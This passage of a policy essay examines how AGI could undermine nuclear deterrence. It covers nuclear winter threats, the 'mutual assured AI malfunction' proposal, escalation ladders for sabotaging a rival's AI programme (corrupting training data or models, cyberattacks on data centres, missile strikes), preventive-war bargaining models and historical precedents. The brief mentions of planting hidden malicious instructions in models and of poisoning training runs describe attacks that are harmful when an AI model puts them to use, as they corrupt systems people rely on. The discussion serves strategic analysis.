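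Nuclear winter would affect both hemispheres, so the threat would hold hostage countries that had done nothing to the state making it. Kahn warned against threatening neutral countries with near annihilation. He wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

Some of these countries would suffer more than the rival. The world stores enough food for about three-quarters of a year, according to a study that Jehn cites. After that, people might eat seaweed, crops moved to warmer regions, or protein that microbes produce in industrial tanks. Jehn thinks the main obstacles lie in trade and cooperation rather than technology. A rich country with a lead in AGI could prepare these foods far more easily than a poor one that imports its grain. The threat might therefore do much less to deter the rival while remaining deadly for everyone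 else.

Many governments already object to this kind of danger. Ross writes that the prospect of climatic disruption was an important reason for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which rejects deterrence altogether. According to UNA-UK, 144 countries, including China, supported the current United Nations study, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. If a state openly threatened to starve these countries, some might press its rival to make concessions. Others would probably impose sanctions on the state making the threat or help its rival look for the bombs.

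The rival would have strong reasons to look for the bombs. In 1962 Popular Science's *Three Ways To End Life On Earth, According To 1962* compared doomsday bombs to a bank robber's bottle of nitroglycerin. The rival could not be sure that the state would use the stockpile only to prevent its own destruction, and giving in to one demand might invite another. It might therefore try to seize the bombs or wreck them with conventional weapons, since modern warheads should not produce a nuclear explosion when damaged. But if the rival missed a second site, or the retaliation system classified the raid as an attack, the attempt could set off the remaining bombs.

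## Attacking the rival's AI programme

The measures described so far are meant to keep a deterrent working after a rival has pulled ahead in AI. A threatened state could instead try to stop the rival from pulling ahead, by sabotaging its AI projects or bombing the data centres that run them. If that worked, the state would not need more silos, a faster launch procedure or a dead hand. But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so attacking either's programme could start a nuclear war.

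### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should make the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The three think that MAIM already roughly describes relations between the AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that governments should make it more stable.

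An attacker could choose from a ladder of increasingly violent steps. The list below combines theirs with a longer one by Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence):

1. Espionage. Hackers and informants find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model, so that it turns out worse than it should. Large training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the victim may never realise.
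3. Open cyberattacks. The attacker shuts down a data centre's cooling or power supply, and the victim can see that somebody did it.
4. Deniable physical sabotage. Hired criminals cut fibre-optic cables or damage the connection to the electricity grid.
5. Missile strikes on data centres and the power stations that supply them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors treat missile strikes as a last resort. Delaney's list also includes assassinating leading researchers, launching nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that its electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics across much of the country.

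According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors add further conditions. Governments should tell each other what each step on the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. They should put large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also allow inspections, which would help a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

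Some of these conditions conflict with other sensible aims. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM should not want data centres to have the best possible cybersecurity, because a rival that cannot see what is happening inside will be more frightened, and one that cannot hack in may bomb them instead. But weak security also makes it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal powerful models, which Hendrycks and his co-authors are equally keen to prevent.

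### When to attack, and on what evidence

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but no comparable event marks when an AI project starts to threaten another country's survival. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but it happens gradually. A country could expand its data centres and training runs a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious reason to act.

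Delaney collects counterarguments, drawing on a reply that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja published to their critics. One is that a threat can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do over a NATO country to be shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Another is that escalating in steps can show where the line is. If China objected to an American project, it would probably begin with cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. These are good answers if AI improves over years. They are weaker if the dangerous phase lasts only weeks, because the attacker then has no time to escalate gradually.

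The attacker also needs to know what its rival is doing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that a government could ever know enough about a rival's AI to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues at RAND expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney is more optimistic about spying, because he thinks American AI companies are too poorly protected to keep China from following their technical progress. But predicting what a new system will make possible is much harder, and many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore have accurate reports and still fail to see the danger, or see it too late. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could probably block the attack, so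 a rival that decides slowly may lose its chance.

### How much an attack would achieve

Mazarr and his colleagues also argue that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that advanced computing is still concentrated in relatively few places. A country could move it underground or train its models across many scattered sites, but this would take a lot of time and money, and its rival might catch up in the meantime.

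After an attack on its computers, a rival would still have what its researchers had learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it hard to see how MAIM would stop the improvements in algorithms and hardware that drive much of the progress in AI. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model. Destroying half of a rival's chips would then set it back about a year, even if it never replaced them, and destroying 90 per cent would set it back a little over three. A one-year delay would more than cancel the seven-month American lead that Pimpale estimates, but the attacker might have to strike again the following year.

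Covert sabotage might do more lasting harm by making a country distrust its own AI. If China hid malicious instructions in an American model, or convincingly claimed that it had, American commanders might hesitate to use the model in weapons or intelligence work. Delaney thinks this could keep the United States from turning a lead in AI into military dominance. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation unaware that its rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

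### Sabotage between nuclear powers

The great powers routinely launch cyberattacks against each other, but they don't fire missiles at each other's territory. A conventional missile flying from China to the United States would look much like a nuclear one on American radar, and the president would have only minutes to decide how to respond. Data centres are also tied to the power grid, the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might not see a strike as limited even if the attacker meant it to be.

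Better protection for AI projects could increase the danger of escalation, because it would rule out the milder forms of attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that saw its rival burying data centres might also decide to strike before the work was finished.

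Mazarr thinks comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction is misleading. The Cold War standoff was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly answer that a cyberattack is very different from a nuclear first strike, but the difference shrinks as the attacks escalate.

Delaney's rough personal estimate is that there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the American government will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States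 backs down. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in war.

Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot compete in AI. Russia would also find it harder to settle the dispute afterwards. China could offer to slow its AI programme if the Americans slowed theirs, but Russia's programme is too small for such an offer to carry much weight.

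### Why a state might fight now to avoid being weaker later

An attack on a rival's AI programme would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because it would aim to stop a future shift in power. The standard account of why states fight preventive wars is in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power.

Suppose that two states are dividing something with a total value of 1, such as territory or influence. State A has an even chance of winning a war over all of it, and would lose 0.2 from the fighting whether or not it won. War is therefore worth 0.3 to A (0.5 × 1 − 0.2). If state B faces the same odds and losses, war is worth 0.3 to B as well, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 0.3. In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' losses from fighting are a and b, both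 prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. That range always exists because war destroys something. It is therefore puzzling that states sometimes fail to settle within it.

One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later want to break. Suppose that B will soon have AGI and could then leave A with a share of only 0.05. B might promise A a permanent share of 0.4, since B would keep 0.6 and avoid a war. But once B had AGI, nothing would make it keep the promise. A therefore expects 0.3 from fighting now and 0.05 from waiting, so it fights, although both states would have been better off with the deal.

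Nuclear weapons change A's decision. If retaliation raises the damage A suffers in a war from 0.2 to 5, five times the value of everything in dispute, war is worth −4.5 to A (0.5 − 5), so A waits even though it expects to end up with almost nothing.

That comparison is with all-out war, but most steps on the MAIM ladder are much smaller. Suppose that an attack on B's data centres has an even chance of working. If it works, A keeps a share of 0.5, and if it fails, A ends up with 0.05. Ignoring the risk of escalation, the attack is worth 0.275. If it also carries a risk r of a nuclear war that would lower A's payoff by 5, it is worth 0.275 − 5r, which is better than waiting only if r is below 4.5 per cent. Even if the attack were certain to work, the risk would have to be below 9 per cent. On these invented numbers, A might well try a covert cyberattack but should not fire missiles at Chinese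 or American soil. A leader who thought he would die if he lost the contest would accept more risk.

The calculation also depends on how sure A is that AGI will be decisive. Waiting looks better if there is some chance that A will keep its present share of 0.5. If no nuclear weapons are involved and decisive AGI would leave A with nothing, a war worth 0.3 to A is better than waiting only when A thinks the chance of that loss is above 40 per cent.

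A secure second strike eases the commitment problem, because a rival can't take everything from a country that can still destroy the rival's cities. If governments came to believe Fearon's argument that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, they would have much less reason to attack each other's AI programmes. But a government that expects its deterrent to fail in a few years has reason to attack soon, if it is ever going to, because its weapons still protect it from retaliation today.

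Other ways of making the promise binding are more speculative. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's governing instructions that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would have to be able to verify that the rule was in place and that the United States had no second, secret system. The American government might also be unwilling to accept such a tight constraint.

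*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins by modelling the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though both would gain from cooperating, which brings the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the rivalry less stable. The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root adds dangers that the two countries share, such as AI escaping human control. He agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that sabotage may be the natural result of the race, but his model gives less reason to find this reassuring.

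### Four things that affect the danger of a preventive attack

A leader's decision to attack would depend on more than two numbers. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework of variables and applies it to three scenarios. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four main variables from a later version of the study, published by RAND.

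The risk of an attack depends partly on what kind of shift in power leaders expect. A large, sudden and permanent shift is the most dangerous. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up. Mazarr expects this slower course. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance.

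The second variable is how effective the available attacks are. A state gains little from bombing a data centre if its rival can carry on elsewhere, and may prefer to spend the money on its own AI. The third variable is what the attacker risks, including retaliation and a wider war.

The last factor is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes both war and intolerable demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. France is far behind the United States in AI, but it has no plans to bomb American data centres because it does not expect the Americans to use AI to subjugate it. Chinese leaders have less reason to be confident of that.

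According to the study, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for building it first. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warns that advisers who persuade leaders that AI is enormously powerful may get them to take its dangers seriously, but may also make them more willing to attack.

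Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, reaches the same conclusion. This fits the four variables, because a country that is behind has to act on a forecast, while one that already has AGI knows what it can do and may be able to use it to make an attack easier and more effective. But both conclusions are judgements about hypothetical situations, and there is no direct evidence to test them against.

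If they are right, the countries that are behind have another reason for alarm. If the leading country attacked their data centres, they might see this as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, particularly if it also disabled communications or power. A state already worried about its second strike might then launch on warning, or activate whatever arrangements it had made for retaliation.

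Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would add to the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else can do, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is dangerous because it rewards governments and companies for neglecting safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but countries that fear sabotage have good reason to be secretive.

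### Doubts about whether states would go to war over AI

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China doing that.

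They do not think these doubts settle the matter. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American government risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles near its coast, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. The first doubt would then disappear, because nobody could still call the danger science fiction, but the other two would remain.

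A war over AI could also begin over Taiwan, which China claims and whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and his co-authors expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that once the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, attacking data centres on American soil would seem much less outlandish. In March 2026, during a conventional war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons.

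### What happened to earlier preventive attacks

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was helping Iraq to build near Baghdad. The raid succeeded and Iraq could not retaliate seriously, but the raid's longer-term effect is much less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had not yet committed to building a bomb, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme that relied on enriching uranium instead. Iraq had made considerable progress by the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which does not seem to have rebuilt it.

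Sabotage has a mixed record too. By most estimates, Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, around 2009 and 2010. It worked for months while Iranian engineers looked for ordinary faults, and MAIM's supporters imagine that corrupting a training run would work in much the same way. Iran then replaced the machines and installed many more, and fifteen years later Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

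States have been more cautious when the target was a great power. In the late 1940s, while only the United States had the bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The American government did not issue such a threat. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The CIA also overestimated how long the American monopoly would last. It thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the test came in August 1949.

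China's nuclear programme came closer to provoking an attack. In 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union might help to restrain it, possibly by force, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power. Within eight years an American president visited Beijing, so those who thought conflict inevitable would have fought a war to prevent a danger that soon receded.

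In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought along the border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack China, which by then had a few nuclear weapons but hardly a secure second-strike capability.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, Russell's proposal and the American discussions about China as precedents for MAIM. These show that governments and serious thinkers have considered stopping a rival's weapons programme by force. But the attacks that actually took place were on Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and the plans against the Soviet Union and China were never carried out. That supports Rendall and his co-authors' doubts about war between nuclear powers, though there are few cases. A reactor is also a much easier target than an AI programme, because it is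 a single building with an obvious purpose, while a data centre may also store hospital records and host online shops.

### Riding out the transition

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would rather make an attack on an AI programme pointless than threaten one. Karl Mueller's chapter, in the same collection as Kreps's, distinguishes three ways a state can keep a rival from attacking its AI programme. It can protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering the rival something, such as information or a share of the technology. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

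*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops mainly the first approach. In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack if it absorbs the blow before responding, so it does not need to launch on warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for AGI in a similar way, by making its AI companies, data centres and supply chains more resilient and by developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its rivals. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

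The main advantage of Rideout is that nobody has to identify the moment when a rival's AI becomes dangerous. A country with good defences can safely be wrong about that for a while. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. A government that can survive its rival's new weapons also has less reason to attack the research behind them. Decoys, mobile launchers and extra communication links would further reduce that incentive by protecting its nuclear arsenal.

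Frelinger and Mueller's approach is a less complete answer for a country that is far behind in AI. The United States can afford to protect both its data centres and its armed forces, but Russia or Pakistan might not be able to buy defences against weapons designed by American AI. If the Americans also made their AI programme impossible to sabotage, such a country would lose one of its few ways of slowing them down. The approach could therefore make the United States safer but its weaker rivals more afraid, unless the United States also reassured them.

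Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would reassure each other by formally promising not to attack the other's AI programme. They would also collect better intelligence on each other's progress, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He and Mueller wrote one of the main critiques of MAIM with a third RAND researcher, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unconnected experts would be.

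Checking whether states keep their promises about AI would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike and run on the same machines. An inspector would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make the difference visible, such as separate hardware for military systems. Companies might comply to keep access to government contracts and valuable markets.

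Rendall and his co-authors see some room for agreement between the United States and China. They doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They also point out that the American government has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it were wholly committed to a race. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if stricter controls failed, because both countries would benefit if whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it.

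The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons. The dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to in November 2026 is about nuclear risks. It could also cover attacks on AI programmes, since a government that expects AI to destroy its deterrent will not separate the two subjects. India and Pakistan set a modest precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of the sites every January. The United States and China could exchange lists of large data centres without revealing much, because most are already visible to satellites. A promise not to attack these sites would be most useful for preventing attacks made in confusion or haste. A government convinced that it was about to lose its deterrent for good would have little reason to keep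 the promise.

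## What would keep the peace if deterrence failed

A nuclear power might scatter its launchers, build more warheads and delegate launch authority, and still lose its ability to retaliate. A rival could then attack it without expecting to lose any cities. War would not necessarily follow, because a country almost certain to lose has good reason to give in before the fighting starts.

### What the stronger side could demand

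Fearon's bargaining model, which explained why a declining state might fight a preventive war, also shows how much the stronger side could gain. Suppose that states A and B each hold half of something worth 1, and that A has a 95 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war. If B's retaliation would do A damage worth 5, war is worth −4.05 to A (0.95 − 5). A would rather give up its own half than fight, so B can safely ignore a threat to invade.

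Now suppose that A finds a way to disarm B, leaving B with a 5 per cent chance of winning a war. If war would cost A only 0.05, it is worth 0.90 to A, much more than the half A already holds. If war would cost B 0.2, it is worth −0.15 to B, so B would be better off handing over everything than fighting. Both sides would therefore do better with a settlement that gives A 0.90 or more than with a war, but B has to concede almost everything.

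Something like this happened in March 1939, when Hitler's government told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that German aircraft would bomb Prague unless he submitted. He signed within hours, and the German army occupied the Czech lands almost without a fight.

A loses bargaining power quickly if it is unsure it can disarm B. In the table, A's assumed loss from war is 5 if B manages to retaliate and 0.05 if it does not.

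| Chance that B retaliates | Value of war to A |
|---|---|
| 100% | −4.05 |
| 20% | −0.09 |
| 10% | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.65 |
| 0% | 0.90 |

If the chance of retaliation is above about 8 per cent, A does better by keeping the half it already has than by attacking. A second strike that might fail can therefore still protect B, provided that A's leaders are also unsure whether it would fail. These numbers are invented, and a leader who cared less about his own cities would accept a higher risk of retaliation.

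### Why war could still break out

B might not believe that A can disarm it. Suppose A demands 0.90, leaving B with 0.10. If B refuses, it keeps its half if A is bluffing but gets a war worth −0.15 if A is not. B should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of a bluff is above about 38 per cent. A could reduce B's doubts by revealing how it tracks B's submarines, but B might then find a way to hide them. The more A's advantage depends on a secret, the harder it is for A to get concessions without a war.

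A might also demand something that B's rulers cannot accept. The model treats a country as one person, but a ruler who expects his enemies to kill or imprison him gains nothing from the share his country keeps. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam stayed, though his army had no realistic chance of winning, and the United States invaded.

Even a ruler who could survive one concession may expect more demands. Six months before Hácha's surrender, Czechoslovakia had given Germany its border regions, including most of its fortifications, which left it much less able to resist the next demand. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. If A asked B to hand over its remaining warheads and close its AI laboratories, B might decide to fight while it still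 had them.

A also has a reason to hurry, because B may recover. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that an attacker that had only disabled the launch network would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even if A destroyed the weapons, B could eventually replace them. A might accept inspections instead of going to war, but only if it trusted them to find hidden warheads.

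These dangers are probably greatest soon after A gains its advantage, while B still doubts that advantage and A fears losing it. A peaceful but very unequal settlement would be more likely if both governments agreed about who would win a war and A's demands left B's rulers alive and in office.

### Conquest or restraint

People disagree about what a country would do with such an advantage. Goldstein and Salib fear it could demand tribute and annex territory. A report quoted by the Modern War Institute at West Point compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs, but the conquistadors also had tens of thousands of local allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic.

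Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that technological superiority does not always bring political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. He also expects ethical, political and international norms to restrain leaders from a disarming strike, which might require hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

A rival that had lost its deterrent might be easier to control than Vietnam or Afghanistan was. China and the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam, and the United States did not invade the North partly because it feared a war with China. The Taliban had refuges in Pakistan, another nuclear power. A country that could disarm its rivals would have much less reason to tolerate such help. It might also need fewer soldiers, because it could use AI to watch an occupied population and drones to patrol the streets.

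The moral and political restraints could weaken too. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that AI would make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. Voters who would never support a nuclear strike might tolerate a campaign of drones and cyberattacks that killed few people and endangered none of their own soldiers. A dictator would face even less opposition at home.

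### Peace under one dominant power

Some political scientists think a world with one dominant power can be especially peaceful. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead after the Cold War was too large for any country to challenge, and that this gave the other powers less reason to compete with each other for security.

Nuno Monteiro disagreed with Wohlforth in his article *Unrest Assured*, pointing out that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the end of the Cold War. A dominant power often wants to change or defend arrangements in distant regions, which brings it into conflict with smaller states. Those states have no great power to protect them, so they may arm themselves or resist rather than trust the dominant power's promises. The dominant power may also stay out of a region and leave its smaller states to fight each other. Wohlforth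 and Monteiro can both be partly right, since wars between great powers can disappear while wars against smaller states continue.

Both of them were describing a world with nuclear deterrence. Monteiro thought that American dominance could last partly because nuclear weapons protected Russia and China, which gave them less reason to form an alliance against the United States. If AGI took that protection away, they would have a much stronger reason to resist but less power to do so. They might submit if resistance looked hopeless. The leading state could make submission easier by offering them security, trade and a share of the benefits of AGI, but it would have to convince them that the offer would last.

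### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The closest historical test is the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union or try to rule the world. Winter-Levy argues that this was because American leaders did not want another war, did not want to look like the aggressor, and doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack.

Their behaviour supports part of this. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. According to a later government count, it had only nine atomic bombs in 1946. A government planning to dominate the world would presumably have built more. In August 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to secure peace, and President Truman's government disowned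 the speech.

But the monopoly gave the United States a smaller advantage than people imagine AGI would bring. In 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe, so war would have been very damaging for the United States. In the model, its cost would be far above 0.05, so the model would predict restraint even if norms had no effect.

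The bomb also won the United States few obvious concessions. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control and give up its bombs, but only after inspections were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, so each side was asking the other to take the risk. Two years later, the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, although it had no bomb. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the first ones could not carry atomic bombs. He broke the blockade with an airlift.

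According to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended, even after American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test. An advantage in AI might end with even less evidence, perhaps because a rival had learned to fool the leader's sensors. The leader could then go on making threats that its rival no longer had to give in to.

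The end of the Second World War is less reassuring about norms. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which could not retaliate. The two countries were already at war, so this does not show that the United States would have started a war. But it suggests that moral objections to nuclear weapons may not prevent their use once a war has begun. Those objections are probably stronger today, after eight decades without nuclear weapons being used in war.

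### Do nuclear weapons prevent wars?

Researchers have also studied this question statistically, usually by comparing pairs of countries over many years. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war drop steeply when both countries have nuclear weapons. When only one has them, both war and lesser military disputes become more likely. If he is right, a country that disarmed its rival would move the pair from the safest group to the most dangerous.

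Using what they considered a better method, Bell and Miller (2015) found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that pairs of nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs of states without nuclear weapons. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear powers were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) explained on a London School of Economics blog that a computational error in the study they checked had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Nuclear powers have other reasons to avoid war with each other, such as the deaths and expense of a conventional war and the distance between most of them.

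Despite this result, nuclear weapons could have a large effect that is hard to detect, because wars are rare and today's nine nuclear powers form only 36 pairs. Bell and Miller also accept that nuclear weapons may deter particular kinds of war, including wars of conquest, which a disarmed country would fear most.

Where only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, Bell and Miller find more low-level conflict between them but not more war. They think this is because countries with nuclear weapons develop wider interests and get into disputes with states they had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* challenges this finding too, arguing that Bell and Miller compared pairs of countries that were too different. It finds that under other methods the evidence of greater aggression weakens, while the evidence that nuclear weapons deter attacks holds up.

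The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is also weak evidence, because even if the risk had been 1 per cent every year, there would have been about a 46 per cent chance of no nuclear war by 2026 (0.99^77).

### Do stronger nuclear powers get what they want?

A disarmed country would have to worry about threats as well as attacks, and researchers disagree about whether nuclear superiority makes threats more effective. Kroenig (2013) says in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that superiority helps in crises between nuclear powers. A related book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, finds that the side with more nuclear weapons was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

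That estimate rests on 52 observations, which count each pair of countries twice, once from each side, and so contain much less independent information than 52 separate cases would. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that Kroenig's result disappeared under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and building the model. Their own results suggest that an assured second strike is important. If that is right, losing the ability to retaliate would hurt a country's bargaining position much more than having fewer warheads than its rival.

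In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing another country to do something. Such threats work best when a state could seize what it wants or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at seizing territory, and using them would usually have serious consequences for the government that did so. Their later book studied 210 threats of this kind, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review from the Arms Control Association. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. When the target had no nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states succeeded only 16 per cent of the time.

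The nuclear states succeeded in only ten of their roughly 50 threats, a total inferred from their 20 per cent success rate. With so few cases, the difference from other states could be partly chance, but the figures show no sign of a large nuclear advantage.

Success rates can also hide differences in bargaining power. The political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and both succeed half the time. If a failed demand brings nothing, the strong states gain 45 per cent on average and the weak ones 15 per cent. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* add that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons. They also question how the researchers decided which side was making the threat, for instance in the Cuban missile crisis.

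Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that a government that knows it is weaker will often back down before a crisis begins, so the crises that do happen tend to involve well-matched states. They expect a large nuclear advantage to matter more when a threat surprises its target, because the target has had no chance to avoid the confrontation. A sudden breakthrough in AI could create this situation, since a rival might already be in a dispute over Taiwan or Ukraine when it learned that its deterrent no longer worked.

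A country with AGI might also be able to seize a port or an island with drones, and to destroy military targets without killing millions of people. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons usually can't do either, so the poor record of nuclear threats is weak evidence about how well threats would work for a country that had AGI and had disarmed its rival.

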